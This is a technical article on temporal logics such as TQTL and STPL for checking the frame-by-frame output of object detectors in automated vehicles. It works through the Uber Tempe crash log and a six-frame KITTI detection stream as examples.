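# Temporal logics over object-detector outputs for monitoring perception systems

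## What a perception system outputs and why it is checked over time

Temporal logics over object-detector outputs are formal languages for stating how a perception system's output should behave from one video frame to the next. In an automated vehicle, the perception system turns data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) into a list of the objects around the vehicle. An engineer writes a requirement as a formula, for instance that an object keeps its class for as long as it stays in view, and a program checks the formula against recorded or live output. Adel Dokhanchi and colleagues published Timed Quality Temporal Logic (TQTL) in 2018. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues, 2022) extended it to Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic (STPL), which can also describe regions of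 the image. Georgios Fainekos and Jyotirmoy Deshmukh worked on both logics.

### The Tempe crash

Hekmatnejad and colleagues motivate their logic with a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with an experimental automated driving system struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), contains a log of how the software classified her and where it expected her to go. In the log, "other" is the software's class for an unknown object.

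| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle (radar) | none |
| 5.2 | other (lidar, as in all later rows) | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the left lane, beside the SUV |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and other | alternates between stationary and left lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the left lane |
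| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the SUV's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the SUV's lane |

The sensors had detected her early enough, but the software mishandled changes of class. It predicted an object's path from the object's earlier positions and the typical goal of its class (a vehicle in a lane usually follows the lane). It discarded the earlier positions whenever the class changed, so each change erased the evidence that she was moving sideways. An object newly classed as "other" had neither earlier positions nor a goal, so the software treated it as standing still.

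The unstable class was one of several problems, and a steady class might not have been enough. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, the software had kept the class from the previous entry and had some history to use, yet it still predicted travel along the lane. According to the NTSB, the design did not account for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. When the software recognised an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact, it held back braking for one second, a delay Uber had built in for fear of false alarms. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the human operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone, and it listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators among the contributing factors.

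Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history across changes of class, to allow for jaywalking and to brake without the delay. In Uber's simulation of the crash, a later version of the software classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. The simulation does not show how much each change contributed. NTSB's log, published in November 2019, does not support an older explanation that still circulates, that the software dismissed the woman as a "false positive". USC Viterbi, the University of Southern California's engineering school, gave that explanation in March 2019.

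### Boxes, classes, scores and track IDs

A perception system performs several tasks, sometimes with one neural network. A detector finds objects in a single frame and returns a bounding box for each, which is an upright rectangle around the object in pixel coordinates. A classifier gives each box a class, such as car or pedestrian, and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Hekmatnejad and colleagues interpret this score as the probability that the class is correct, but classes scored 0.8 are not necessarily correct 80% of the time.

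A tracker matches the boxes in a new frame to objects from earlier frames and gives each object a track ID, so that later software can recognise it. If the tracker waits for several matches before it reports an object, one missed frame can remove the object from the output for several frames. *Albireo* (2026), a paper on video detection for small devices, uses the term *detector flicker* for cases where an object stays visible but its score briefly drops below the detector's threshold. *Albireo* bridges these gaps by keeping an unmatched object alive for up to two rounds of detection. Longer windows of five or eight rounds lowered accuracy because outdated boxes lingered.

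The result is a data stream, a sequence of frames that each have a time stamp and a set of detected objects with their attributes. The stream below comes from Hekmatnejad and colleagues, who ran the SqueezeDet detector on six frames from KITTI, a public collection of driving recordings, and assumed a rate of 25 frames per second. SqueezeDet detects cars, cyclists and pedestrians. Each box is given by its left, top, right and bottom edges, in pixels from the top left corner of the image.

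| Frame | Time (s) | ID | Box | Class | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 1 | 58, 151, 220, 287 | car | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0.00 | 2 | 479, 124, 690, 382 | cyclist | 0.75 |
| 0 | 0.00 | 3 | 522, 130, 632, 377 | pedestrian | 0.63 |
| 0 | 0.00 | 4 | 861, 133, 954, 329 | pedestrian | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.04 | 1 | 61, 152, 217, 283 | car | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.04 | 2 | 493, 111, 699, 383 | cyclist | 0.57 |
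| 1 | 0.04 | 3 | 877, 136, 972, 330 | pedestrian | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 1 | 58, 143, 220, 271 | car | 0.89 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 2 | 511, 107, 724, 367 | pedestrian | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 3 | 911, 115, 1001, 340 | pedestrian | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 1 | 56, 139, 216, 266 | car | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 2 | 493, 111, 705, 380 | cyclist | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 3 | 541, 125, 649, 351 | pedestrian | 0.72 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 4 | 926, 107, 1004, 302 | car | 0.58 |
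| 3 | 0.12 | 5 | 938, 118, 998, 332 | pedestrian | 0.76 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 1 | 53, 139, 217, 265 | car | 0.91 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 2 | 551, 126, 658, 356 | pedestrian | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 1 | 52, 140, 216, 264 | car | 0.92 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 2 | 506, 104, 695, 368 | cyclist | 0.62 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 3 | 552, 115, 669, 362 | pedestrian | 0.68 |

Hekmatnejad and colleagues assigned these IDs by hand, without a tracker, and they note that some objects are not tracked correctly. The car on the left keeps ID 1 throughout, but ID 3 switches between people. In frame 0 it belongs to someone near the middle of the image, and in frame 1 it belongs to someone 350 pixels further right, who had ID 4 in frame 0. In frame 3 it is back in the middle.

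From frame 1 on, the class of ID 2 changes with every frame. Intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together, helps to explain these changes. The ID 2 boxes in frames 1 and 2 have an IoU of 0.76, so SqueezeDet very probably changed the class of the same object from cyclist to pedestrian. In frame 4, the ID 2 box is only half as wide as in frame 3. Its IoU is 0.43 with the previous ID 2 box and 0.82 with the previous ID 3 box, so this change of class looks like a numbering error combined with a missed cyclist. The narrow pedestrian box in frames 0, 3 and 5 lies entirely inside the cyclist's box, which suggests that SqueezeDet reported one person on a bicycle twice.

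### What frame-by-frame scores leave out

Researchers usually judge a detector by its average precision (AP). People draw the correct boxes, called the ground truth. A detection is a true positive if it has the right class and its IoU with a correct box exceeds a chosen threshold. Otherwise it is a false positive, and a real object without a matching detection is a false negative. Precision is the share of detections that are true positives, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. Lowering the confidence threshold lets in more detections, which raises recall and tends to lower precision. AP is the area under the resulting precision-recall curve, and mean average precision (mAP) is the average of AP over the classes.

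Mean average precision (mAP) does not depend on the order of the frames. In *A Delay Metric for Video Object Detection*, Mao, Yang and Dally (2019) compare a detector that finds an object only in the later half of its appearances with one that finds it in every other frame. The first is late and the second flickers, but both get the same mAP. Mao and colleagues also deleted the first five detections of every object from a standard detector's output. Its mAP fell from 0.64 to 0.63, while their measure of detection delay rose from 9.0 to 13.8 frames.

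AP ignores track IDs, so an identity switch does not lower it. Common tracking scores such as MOTA do count identity switches, but MOTA adds them to missed objects and false detections, so the total does not show which error occurred or when. A good tracker can also hide an unstable detector, as Wang, Meng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Stable 3D Object Detection*. Their Stability Index compares the confidence, position, size and heading of each detected object across consecutive frames. They computed it for eleven detectors on Waymo's driving data and report no evident correlation between accuracy and stability, but their own figures for vehicles give a correlation of about 0.83. Some detectors are exceptions to this trend. TransFusion is the most accurate (79.0), but its Stability Index of 82.3 is lower than those of six less accurate detectors.

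Some newer scores need no ground truth. *PTC-IoU* (2026) measures how much of the detector's total confidence carries over from one frame to the next. Suppose two cars with scores of 0.9 and 0.8 are in view, and in the next frame the detector finds only the first, with a score of 0.7. The shared confidence is 0.7, the combined total is 1.7 + 0.7 − 0.7 = 1.7, and the persistence is 0.7 / 1.7, or about 0.41. The low value indicates a problem but not which car vanished or whether it came back. The score also uses one fixed definition of consistency. An engineer may want to tolerate a gap of one frame but forbid a gap of ten, or to allow a change of class only in an object's first second, and a language for writing such rules helps.

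### Always, eventually, next and until

Temporal logic starts from statements that are true or false at each frame. Let *p* be "the frame contains a cyclist". In the KITTI stream *p* is true in frames 0, 1, 3 and 5 and false in frames 2 and 4. Temporal operators build longer statements out of such simple ones, and each is true or false at a given frame:

- **Next** (○*p*) is true if there is a following frame and *p* is true in it. It is true at frame 0 and false at frame 1.
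- **Eventually** (◇*p*) is true if *p* holds now or in some later frame. It is true at every frame here.
- **Always** (□*p*) is true if *p* holds now and in every later frame. It is false at frame 0.
- **Until** (*p* U *q*) is true if *q* holds now or in some later frame and *p* holds in every frame before that one, starting from the current frame. If *q* is "some car scores above 0.88", which first holds in frame 2, then *p* U *q* is true at frame 0.

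Operators can be nested. For example, □(*p* → ○*p*) means that whenever a frame contains a cyclist, the next frame does too. This fails at frame 1 because the detector labels the cyclist as a pedestrian in the next frame. It would also fail at frame 5, but only because the recording ends and there is no next frame. For this case, STPL has a *weak next* operator, which is always true at the last frame of a recording.

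Metric Temporal Logic (MTL), which Ron Koymans introduced in 1990, attaches time limits to the operators. ◇[0, 0.05] *p* means that *p* holds at some frame within the next 0.05 seconds. The formula □(¬*p* → ◇[0, 0.05] *p*), where ¬ means "not", requires every frame without a cyclist to be followed within 0.05 seconds by a frame with one. The KITTI stream satisfies this formula because both gaps last a single frame, but it would not satisfy it with a limit of 0.03 seconds. Signal Temporal Logic (STL), which Oded Maler and Dejan Nickovic introduced in 2004, applies the same timed operators to measured quantities, so a basic statement can be "the distance to the car ahead is more than ten metres".

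A monitor is a program that takes a formula and a data stream and checks whether the stream satisfies the formula. Its result applies only to that data and doesn't prove how the detector will behave on other roads. An offline monitor has the complete recording, so it can use any later frames the formula requires. An online monitor receives frames as they arrive and may have to wait for later ones. It can report a violation of □*p* at the first frame without a cyclist, but it can never confirm □*p* while the vehicle is still driving. A timed formula limits the wait. Operators that refer to the past avoid it, and STPL has two: *previous* refers to the frame before, and *p since q* means that *q* held at some frame up to now and *p* has held at every frame after it.

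Monitors for autonomous systems have traditionally checked statements about a few state variables, such as speed or position. With cameras, the system must first turn pixels into such statements. Kapoor, Kapoor and Hammer (2026) argue in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* that the extra learned components for this step are often brittle, and instead monitor a network's internal representations of the scene. With TQTL and STPL, the monitor checks the detector's output itself.

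MTL and STL are poorly suited to monitoring detector outputs because they work with a fixed set of statements or signals, while the number of objects changes from frame to frame. If *p* means "a cyclist is present", a stream in which one cyclist vanishes just as another appears satisfies □*p* (always *p*). A rule about the *same* cyclist has to pick out an object in one frame and refer back to it in a later one. TQTL and STPL make this possible with object quantifiers and freeze quantifiers.

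## Referring to detected objects across frames

An engineer can fit detector output into STL's fixed list of signals by reserving signals for a set number of objects, for example five classes and five scores for the KITTI stream. That stream has five objects in frame 3 but only two in frame 4, where three of the class signals would have no meaningful value. A sixth object would have no signal. The engineer would also have to repeat each rule for every reserved slot. Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues (2021), who built the monitoring tool *PerceMon*, point out that no monitor of this kind can handle arbitrarily many objects per frame.

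STL also has no operator that stores a value for later comparison. It is easy to write "the score stays above 0.8", where the threshold is a constant, but hard to write "the score never falls more than 10% below any earlier score", where the threshold depends on a score that is unknown until the monitor runs. A delayed copy of the signal helps only if the engineer knows the delay in advance.

An extension called STL\* stores the current value of a signal *s* in a variable *v*, so the rule about scores becomes □ *v*.□(*s* ≥ 0.9*v*). The car on the left of the KITTI images satisfies it, since its score stays between 0.88 and 0.92. ID 2 violates it, since its score drops from 0.75 to 0.57 between frames 0 and 1. *Fast Robust Monitoring for Signal Temporal Logic with Value Freezing Operators (STL\*)* (Ghorbel and Prabhu, 2024) gives other uses, such as finding a local maximum of unknown height.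 STL\* still needs a fixed list of signals, so it can't follow objects that come and go. TQTL stores a moment instead of a value, then selects objects from the frame at that moment.

### The freeze quantifier

The freeze operator comes from Timed Propositional Temporal Logic (TPTL), which Rajeev Alur and Thomas Henzinger developed. To evaluate *x*.φ, the monitor stores the current time in *x* and then evaluates φ. When the monitor evaluates part of φ at a later time τ, the difference τ − *x* is the time that has passed since it stored *x*.

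With this operator, the time limits of MTL become ordinary comparisons:

- ◇[*a*, *b*] φ becomes *x*.◇(*a* ≤ τ − *x* ≤ *b* ∧ φ)
- □[*a*, *b*] φ becomes *x*.□(*a* ≤ τ − *x* ≤ *b* → φ)
- φ U[*a*, *b*] ψ becomes *x*.(φ U (*a* ≤ τ − *x* ≤ *b* ∧ ψ))

*Eventually* uses "and" (∧) because it requires one frame that both lies within the limits and satisfies φ. *Always* uses "implies" (→) so that frames outside the limits are ignored. With "and", □ would require every later frame to lie within the limits.

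The MTL rule about gaps between cyclist detections, □(¬*p* → ◇[0, 0.05] *p*), becomes □(¬*p* → *x*.◇(τ − *x* ≤ 0.05 ∧ *p*)), where *p* again means "the frame contains a cyclist". At frame 2 the monitor stores 0.08 in *x*. Frame 3 has a cyclist and a time stamp of 0.12, so τ − *x* is 0.04 and the condition holds.

TPTL has two forms of time constraint. Alur and Henzinger's form, which TQTL follows, compares two stored times, as in *x* ≤ *y* + 4, so a formula has to freeze the later moment too. Jean-François Raskin's form, which STPL and the rewritings above use, compares the current time with one stored time. Dokhanchi, Hoxha and colleagues (2016) chose Raskin's form in *An Efficient Algorithm for Monitoring Practical TPTL Specifications* because it keeps time variables independent of each other, which their fast algorithm requires.

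### What TPTL can express and MTL cannot

The rewritings turn every MTL formula into a TPTL formula. The reverse does not work in general, because each time limit in MTL starts counting when its own operator starts. Suppose an engineer wants to find the moments from which the cyclist disappears and comes back within 0.1 seconds in total. In TPTL this is

*x*.◇(¬*p* ∧ ◇(*p* ∧ τ − *x* ≤ 0.1))

The formula is true at frame 1 because the cyclist is missing in frame 2 and back in frame 3, 0.08 seconds after frame 1. It is false at frame 0 because frame 3 comes 0.12 seconds later. The MTL formula ◇[0, 0.1](¬*p* ∧ ◇[0, 0.1] *p*) is true at frame 0 because it allows 0.1 seconds for the disappearance and another 0.1 for the return. Reducing both limits to 0.05 seconds would be too strict, because it would exclude a disappearance after 0.08 seconds followed by a return 0.01 seconds later.

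If frames arrive at perfectly regular intervals, the engineer can list every way of dividing up the 0.1 seconds. Alur and Henzinger proved that MTL and TPTL are equally expressive when time stamps are whole numbers, as frame numbers are, but this does not hold for real-valued time stamps. In *On the Expressiveness of TPTL and MTL*, Bouyer, Chevalier and Markey (2005) proved that no MTL formula is equivalent to a TPTL formula of the form above. For any MTL formula, they construct two nearly identical sequences of events on which the MTL formula has the same truth value but the TPTL formula does not.

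This proof assumes sampled time, where a monitor evaluates formulas only at recorded events, as it does with video frames. In continuous time, MTL can express this formula, so Bouyer and colleagues used a different one to show that TPTL is more expressive there too. Past operators make MTL more expressive but do not close the gap. According to *On Expressive Powers of Timed Logics* (2011), TPTL formulas whose only temporal operator is *eventually* can express properties over sampled time that MTL with past operators cannot. Foughali's *Revisiting the expressiveness of Metric Temporal Logic* (2026) disproves a side result of Bouyer and colleagues about MTL in sampled and continuous time, but their comparison of TPTL with MTL stands.

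The TPTL formula above has only one time variable, so it belongs to the "almost arbitrarily nested" (AAN) fragment, which a monitor can check efficiently.

### The object quantifier

TPTL still uses fixed statements such as *p*, so it cannot distinguish one cyclist from another. TQTL adds the object quantifiers ∃id@*x*, which means "for some object in frame *x*", and ∀id@*x*, which means "for every object in frame *x*". The variable id then holds the object's track ID for the rest of the formula, so the formula can refer to the same object in other frames.

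*Spatio-Temporal Grounding of Large Language Models from Perception Streams* (2026) describes a newer query language for perception streams, in which queries are patterns over consecutive frames. A query for a pedestrian followed by a pedestrian matches frames 4 and 5 of the KITTI stream, because both contain one. Adding a quantifier makes the query require the *same* pedestrian in both frames, and it then finds no match because the pedestrian has ID 2 in frame 4 and ID 3 in frame 5. The two boxes are almost identical, so this is probably one person with two IDs.

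TQTL has the same weakness, since it identifies objects only by their IDs. In *Systems and Methods for Evaluating Perception Systems for Autonomous Vehicles*, a patent application that sets out TQTL in full, Fainekos, Ben Amor and colleagues (2020) assume that every object has one unique ID throughout the stream.

The monitoring tool *Reelay* (2026) has quantifiers that range over all identifiers that have appeared so far, not only those in one frame. At frame 4 of the KITTI stream, such a quantifier ranges over IDs 1 to 5, while TQTL's ∃id@*x* ranges only over IDs 1 and 2.

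### The TQTL grammar

A TQTL formula φ has one of eight forms:

φ ::= ⊤ | π | *x*.φ | ∃id@*x*, φ | *x* ≤ *y* + *n* | ¬φ | φ₁ ∨ φ₂ | φ₁ U φ₂

| Form | How to read it |
|---|---|
| ⊤ | true |
| π | a predicate, which compares a function of one or more objects, each in a given frame, with a constant |
| *x*.φ | store the current frame in *x*, then evaluate φ |
| ∃id@*x*, φ | some object in frame *x* makes φ true |
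| *x* ≤ *y* + *n* | frame *x* is at most *n* frames later than frame *y* |
| ¬φ | φ is false |
| φ₁ ∨ φ₂ | φ₁ or φ₂ is true, or both are |
| φ₁ U φ₂ | φ₁ holds until φ₂ does |

The other operators are abbreviations. For instance, ◇φ is ⊤ U φ, □φ is ¬◇¬φ, and ∀id@*x*, φ is ¬∃id@*x*, ¬φ. TQTL gives each formula a quality value, a number that is positive if the stream satisfies the formula, but the examples here only need true and false.

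The grammar has no *next* operator, but a formula can pick out the next frame with a second time variable. If *x* already holds the current frame, ◇*y*.(¬(*y* ≤ *x*) ∧ *y* ≤ *x* + 1 ∧ φ) is true exactly when there is a next frame and φ is true in it.

Fainekos and colleagues give an example for a car that follows a cyclist. If the detector reports a cyclist with a score above 0.7, it should still report that object as a cyclist, with a score above 0.6, during the next five frames:

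□*x*.∀id@*x*, ((C(*x*, id) = cyclist ∧ P(*x*, id) > 0.7) → □*y*.((*x* ≤ *y* ∧ *y* ≤ *x* + 5) → (C(*y*, id) = cyclist ∧ P(*y*, id) > 0.6)))

C(*x*, id) is the class of object id in frame *x*, and P(*x*, id) is its confidence score in that frame. For each frame *x* and each object id in it, the monitor checks whether the object is a cyclist with a high enough score. If it is, the monitor checks the object again in each later frame *y* within five frames of *x*.

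In the KITTI stream, only ID 2 in frame 0 has a high enough score (0.75) to trigger the rule. The stream violates the rule in frame 1, where the score is 0.57, one frame before the class changes.

A predicate can also relate two objects in different frames. Fainekos and colleagues relax the rule so that it also accepts a pedestrian with a score above 0.6 whose box centre is less than 40 pixels from the cyclist's earlier position. This does not help in frame 1 of the KITTI stream, where the only pedestrian is about 340 pixels away.

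### Choosing an object with or without its frame

TQTL predicates always include the frame, as in P(*x*, id). STPL omits it and writes P(id), so the frame depends on the quantifier. The quantifier ∃id@*x* freezes the current frame as *x* and chooses an object from it in one step. P(id) is then the object's score in frame *x*, even after evaluation moves to another frame. After ∃id without a frame, P(id) is the object's score in the frame being evaluated.

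The difference is easy to miss. Hekmatnejad and colleagues give the requirement that some car in the current frame must reach a score above 0.9 within 1.5 seconds, and write it as

∃id@*x*.(C(id) = car ∧ ◇(τ − *x* ≤ 1.5 ∧ P(id) > 0.9))

At frame 0 of the KITTI stream, the only car has ID 1 and a score of 0.88, which rises to 0.92 in frame 3, so the stream should satisfy the requirement. Under Hekmatnejad and colleagues' definitions, however, the quantifier ties id to frame 0, so P(id) stays at 0.88 and the formula is false. The formula *x*.∃id.(C(id) = car ∧ ◇(τ − *x* ≤ 1.5 ∧ P(id) > 0.9)) expresses the requirement correctly because it stores the time for the deadline without tying id to a frame, so P(id) can change.

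To compare an object's current class with its earlier class, a formula needs two variables, one with a frame and one without, and a condition that they hold the same ID, written id₁ = id₂ in STPL.

### An object keeps its class until it disappears

The rule has to apply to every object in every frame, and the monitor has to remember the frame in which it chose the object. The formula therefore starts with □∀id₁@*x*. A second □ moves on to the later frames, and ∀id₂ goes through the objects in each of them. Only the object with the same ID matters, which gives the condition id₂ = id₁. Finally, the two classes must agree:

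□∀id₁@*x*.□∀id₂.(id₂ = id₁ → C(id₂) = C(id₁))

C(id₁) is the class in frame *x*, and C(id₂) is the class in the later frame. Starting from frame 0, the object with ID 2 has the class cyclist in frames 0 and 1 and pedestrian in frame 2, so the formula is false. Hekmatnejad and colleagues reach the same result with a slightly longer formula, which also gives the detector one second to classify a new object. They put the change in frame 1 when discussing the result, but in frame 2 in their table and introduction.

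This formula does not quite match the English rule, because it continues to apply if an object disappears and comes back. A formula that stops at the disappearance needs two parts:

- *same* is ∃id₂.(id₂ = id₁ ∧ C(id₂) = C(id₁)), which means that the object is present and has its earlier class.
- *gone* is ∀id₂.¬(id₂ = id₁), which means that no object in the frame has this ID.

The rule is then □∀id₁@*x*.(□*same* ∨ (*same* U *gone*)). The first alternative covers objects that stay until the end of the recording. The two formulas disagree about ID 4:

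| ID | Classes in the six frames | Same class in all later frames | Same class until it disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | car throughout | satisfied | satisfied |
| 2 | cyclist, cyclist, pedestrian, cyclist, pedestrian, cyclist | violated from frame 2 | violated from frame 2 |
| 3 | pedestrian, but absent in frame 4 | satisfied | satisfied |
| 4 | pedestrian in frame 0, car in frame 3, otherwise absent | violated in frame 3 | satisfied |
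| 5 | pedestrian in frame 3, otherwise absent | satisfied | satisfied |

Whether ID 4 should count as a violation depends on what the engineer wants to test. If a tracker gives a pedestrian's ID to a car three frames later, the tracker has made a mistake, but the detector may not have. The formula also cannot distinguish tracker errors from detector errors for ID 2, whose class changes in frames 2 and 4 probably have different causes.

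### Absent objects

A formula can refer to the score of an object that is not in the frame. In both TQTL and STPL, every comparison with a missing attribute is false, so ¬(P(id) ≥ 0.5) and P(id) < 0.5, which are equivalent for ordinary numbers, have different values when the object is absent. ID 5 appears only in frame 3. If the monitor binds id to 5 in that frame without also binding the frame, and then moves on to frame 4, P(id) ≥ 0.5 and P(id) < 0.5 are both false, but ¬(P(id) ≥ 0.5) is true.

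This can reverse the result of a whole check. Every score in the KITTI stream is at least 0.57, so the stream satisfies □∀id.□¬(P(id) < 0.5). But it violates □∀id.□(P(id) ≥ 0.5), because IDs 3, 4 and 5 are each missing from some later frame. An engineer who wants to tolerate disappearances should state this in the formula, as in the condition *gone*, rather than rely on the direction of an inequality.

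TQTL checks for an object in the frame given in the predicate, while STPL's definition, taken literally, checks the current frame, even if the quantifier has tied the object to an earlier one. For example, suppose ID 4 is a pedestrian in frame 0 and absent from frame 1. If a formula binds ID 4 and frame 0, then moves to frame 1, TQTL still evaluates the object's class in frame 0 as pedestrian, but under STPL's definition C(id) = pedestrian is false. The difference matters for rules that compare a vanished object with a possible successor under another ID.

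∀ belongs with "implies" and ∃ with "and", as □ and ◇ do in the time limits above. If an engineer wrote ∃id₂.(id₂ = id₁ → C(id₂) = C(id₁)) in the class rule, ID 2 would pass in frame 2, because taking the car with ID 1 as id₂ makes id₂ = id₁ false and the implication true. One of the example rules in Balakrishnan and colleagues' *PerceMon* has this form. It should require each object's box to overlap its own box in the previous frame, but as printed, any object with a different ID in the previous frame is enough to satisfy it.

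Rules that start with □∀ also hold for a frame without detected objects, because there is nothing to check. A detector that never reports anything therefore satisfies the class rule, so an engineer needs other rules, or ground truth, to catch missed objects.

### The first and last frames

No finite recording satisfies a rule of the form □○φ, because *next* (○) is false at the last frame. The rule can hold if it uses *weak next* (○ʷ) instead. The formula ○ʷφ is equivalent to ¬○¬φ. At the last frame, ○¬φ is false, so its negation is true. At every other frame, the two negations cancel out, leaving ○φ.

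*Weak previous*, ⊙ʷ, is likewise true at the start of a recording. STPL rules use it to find new objects. The condition ⊙ʷ∀id₃.¬(id₃ = id₁) means that no object in the previous frame had the ID of id₁. In the KITTI stream, it is true for all four objects in frame 0, for IDs 4 and 5 in frame 3, and for ID 3 in frame 5. An ordinary *previous* that is false at frame 0 would leave out the first four. Hekmatnejad and colleagues use this condition in a rule that every new object must stay for two more frames. Because the operator is weak, the rule also covers ID 4 in frame 0, which is gone in frame 1.

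Weak operators do not remove every effect of the recording ending. ID 3 first appears in frame 5 and passes the rule about staying, because □ covers only recorded frames and there are none left. With *eventually*, the missing frames can instead make a rule fail. For example, a rule that an object must receive a class within one second fails if the recording stops half a second after the object appears and the detector has not yet classified it, even though half a second remained.

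## Scoring a stream with quality values

The KITTI stream violates the cyclist rule in two ways. In frame 1 the cyclist's confidence score is 0.57, just below the required 0.6, and in frame 2 the class changes to pedestrian. A true-or-false monitor returns false for both. The sign of a TQTL quality value gives the same verdict, and the value's magnitude is meant to show how clear the verdict is.

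Engineers can use quality values to search for failures. If two simulated drives both satisfy a rule, the one with the lower value is closer to violating it, so a search program can look for failures near it. Persephone, the TQTL monitor that Fainekos and colleagues describe, builds on S-TaLiRo, a toolbox for this kind of search.

### How TQTL computes a value

Fainekos and colleagues assign a value to each type of formula, starting with the predicates. The rows for the two predicates give the definitions for "greater than" and "equals".

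| Formula | Quality value |
|---|---|
| ⊤ | +∞ |
| P(*x*, id) > *c* | P(*x*, id) − *c*, or −∞ if the object is not in frame *x* |
| C(*x*, id) = *c* | +∞ if the object is in frame *x* and has class *c*, otherwise −∞ |
| *x* ≤ *y* + *n* | +∞ if true, otherwise −∞ |
| *x*.φ | the value of φ with the current frame stored in *x* |
| ¬φ | the value of φ with its sign reversed |
| φ₁ ∨ φ₂ | the larger of the two values |
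| ∃id@*x*, φ | the largest value of φ over all objects in frame *x* |
| φ₁ U φ₂ | the largest value, over all frames *j* from now on, of the smaller of φ₂ at *j* and the minimum of φ₁ from now to *j* |

The values of the remaining operators follow from the formulas they abbreviate. Since φ ∧ ψ stands for ¬(¬φ ∨ ¬ψ), its value is −max(−φ, −ψ), which equals min(φ, ψ). Similarly, ∀ takes the minimum over the objects in a frame, ◇ the maximum over the current and later frames, and □ the minimum over those frames. An implication φ → ψ stands for ¬φ ∨ ψ, so its value is max(−φ, ψ). Both calculations below depend on this last rule.

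A stream satisfies a formula only if the formula's value at frame 0 is greater than zero. If the value is exactly zero, the stream satisfies neither the formula nor its negation. For example, the car scores 0.88 in frame 0, so "the car scores above 0.88" has the value 0.88 − 0.88 = 0 and correctly counts as not satisfied. The negation, "the car does not score above 0.88", is true, but it also has the value 0 and counts as not satisfied. Such ties are fairly likely when scores have only two decimal places.

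The definition of *until* also differs from the usual one, because the minimum in the last row of the table includes the frame in which φ₂ holds. Under the usual definition, the KITTI stream satisfies "there is a cyclist until some car scores above 0.88" with a value of 0.01. Under the printed definition, the value is 0 and the stream does not satisfy the formula, because the cyclist is labeled a pedestrian in the frame where the car's score first exceeds 0.88. *Always* and *eventually* are unaffected because their φ₁ is ⊤.

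### Predicates with and without a scale

A predicate about a confidence score or a distance can return a margin. For example, a score of 0.57 is 0.03 below a threshold of 0.6. There is no natural distance between "cyclist" and "pedestrian", so a class predicate returns only +∞ or −∞. A predicate that checks for a cyclist returns −∞ both when the detector labels the cyclist as a pedestrian and when it misses the cyclist.

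This means the value gives no warning of a class change. If a detector reports a cyclist with a score of 0.9 in every frame, the cyclist rule has a value of 0.3, the margin above 0.6. If the class then flips in a single frame, the value drops to −0.2, no matter how close the detector was to switching class in the frames before.

Fainekos and colleagues leave the scoring functions to the engineer, who could define a scale for classes. Many detectors compute a score for every class and report only the highest. Hekmatnejad and colleagues describe a possible extension of STPL that gives each object a probability for each of several classes. The rule could then require that the *cyclist* score stay above 0.6. In frame 2 of the KITTI stream, ID 2 is a pedestrian with a score of 0.65. If its scores for all classes added up to 1, its cyclist score would be at most 0.35, and the margin would be −0.25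 or lower instead of −∞.

### The cyclist rule on the six frames

The monitor evaluates the cyclist rule, an implication, for every object in every frame. The antecedent is that the object is a cyclist with a score above 0.7, and the consequent is that it stays a cyclist with a score above 0.6 during the next five frames. For a car or a pedestrian, the antecedent is −∞, so the implication is +∞ and does not affect the minimum. Only the four frames in which ID 2 is a cyclist can affect it.

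| Starting frame | Score | Antecedent (score − 0.7) | Consequent | Implication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.05 | −∞ | max(−0.05, −∞) = −0.05 |
| 1 | 0.57 | −0.13 | −∞ | max(0.13, −∞) = 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.59 | −0.11 | −∞ | max(0.11, −∞) = 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.62 | −0.08 | 0.02 | max(0.08, 0.02) = 0.08 |

The consequent is −∞ in the first three rows because ID 2 is a pedestrian in frames 2 and 4. The value of the whole formula is the smallest entry in the last column, −0.05, so the stream violates the rule.

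The number −0.05 measures how far the score in frame 0 exceeded 0.7, not how the detector treated the cyclist in later frames.

### The relaxed rule

The relaxed rule, which also accepts a pedestrian with a score above 0.6 less than 40 pixels from the cyclist's starting position, is meant for a vehicle whose motion prediction can cope with a cyclist who briefly becomes a pedestrian. In each frame, the monitor takes the larger value of the two alternatives. Starting from frame 0, where the centre of the cyclist's box is at (584.5, 253), the values are:

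| Frame | Still a cyclist | Nearest pedestrian | Distance margin (pixels) | Score margin | Pedestrian alternative | Larger value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.15 | ID 3 | 32.5 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| 1 | −0.03 | ID 3 | −300.6 | 0.04 | −300.6 | −0.03 |
| 2 | −∞ | ID 2 | 3.3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 3 | −0.01 | ID 3 | 21.7 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 4 | −∞ | ID 2 | 16.7 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
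| 5 | 0.02 | ID 3 | 10.2 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The consequent is the minimum of the last column, −0.03, and the implication is max(−0.05, −0.03) = −0.03. The other three starting frames give positive values as before, so the formula's value is −0.03. The relaxed rule allows both changes of class but not the weak detection in frame 1.

Fainekos and colleagues report that their KITTI recording violates the first rule and satisfies the relaxed one. Their result does not conflict with the −0.03 here, because they used a different excerpt, in which frames 84 and 85 contain a pedestrian instead of a cyclist.

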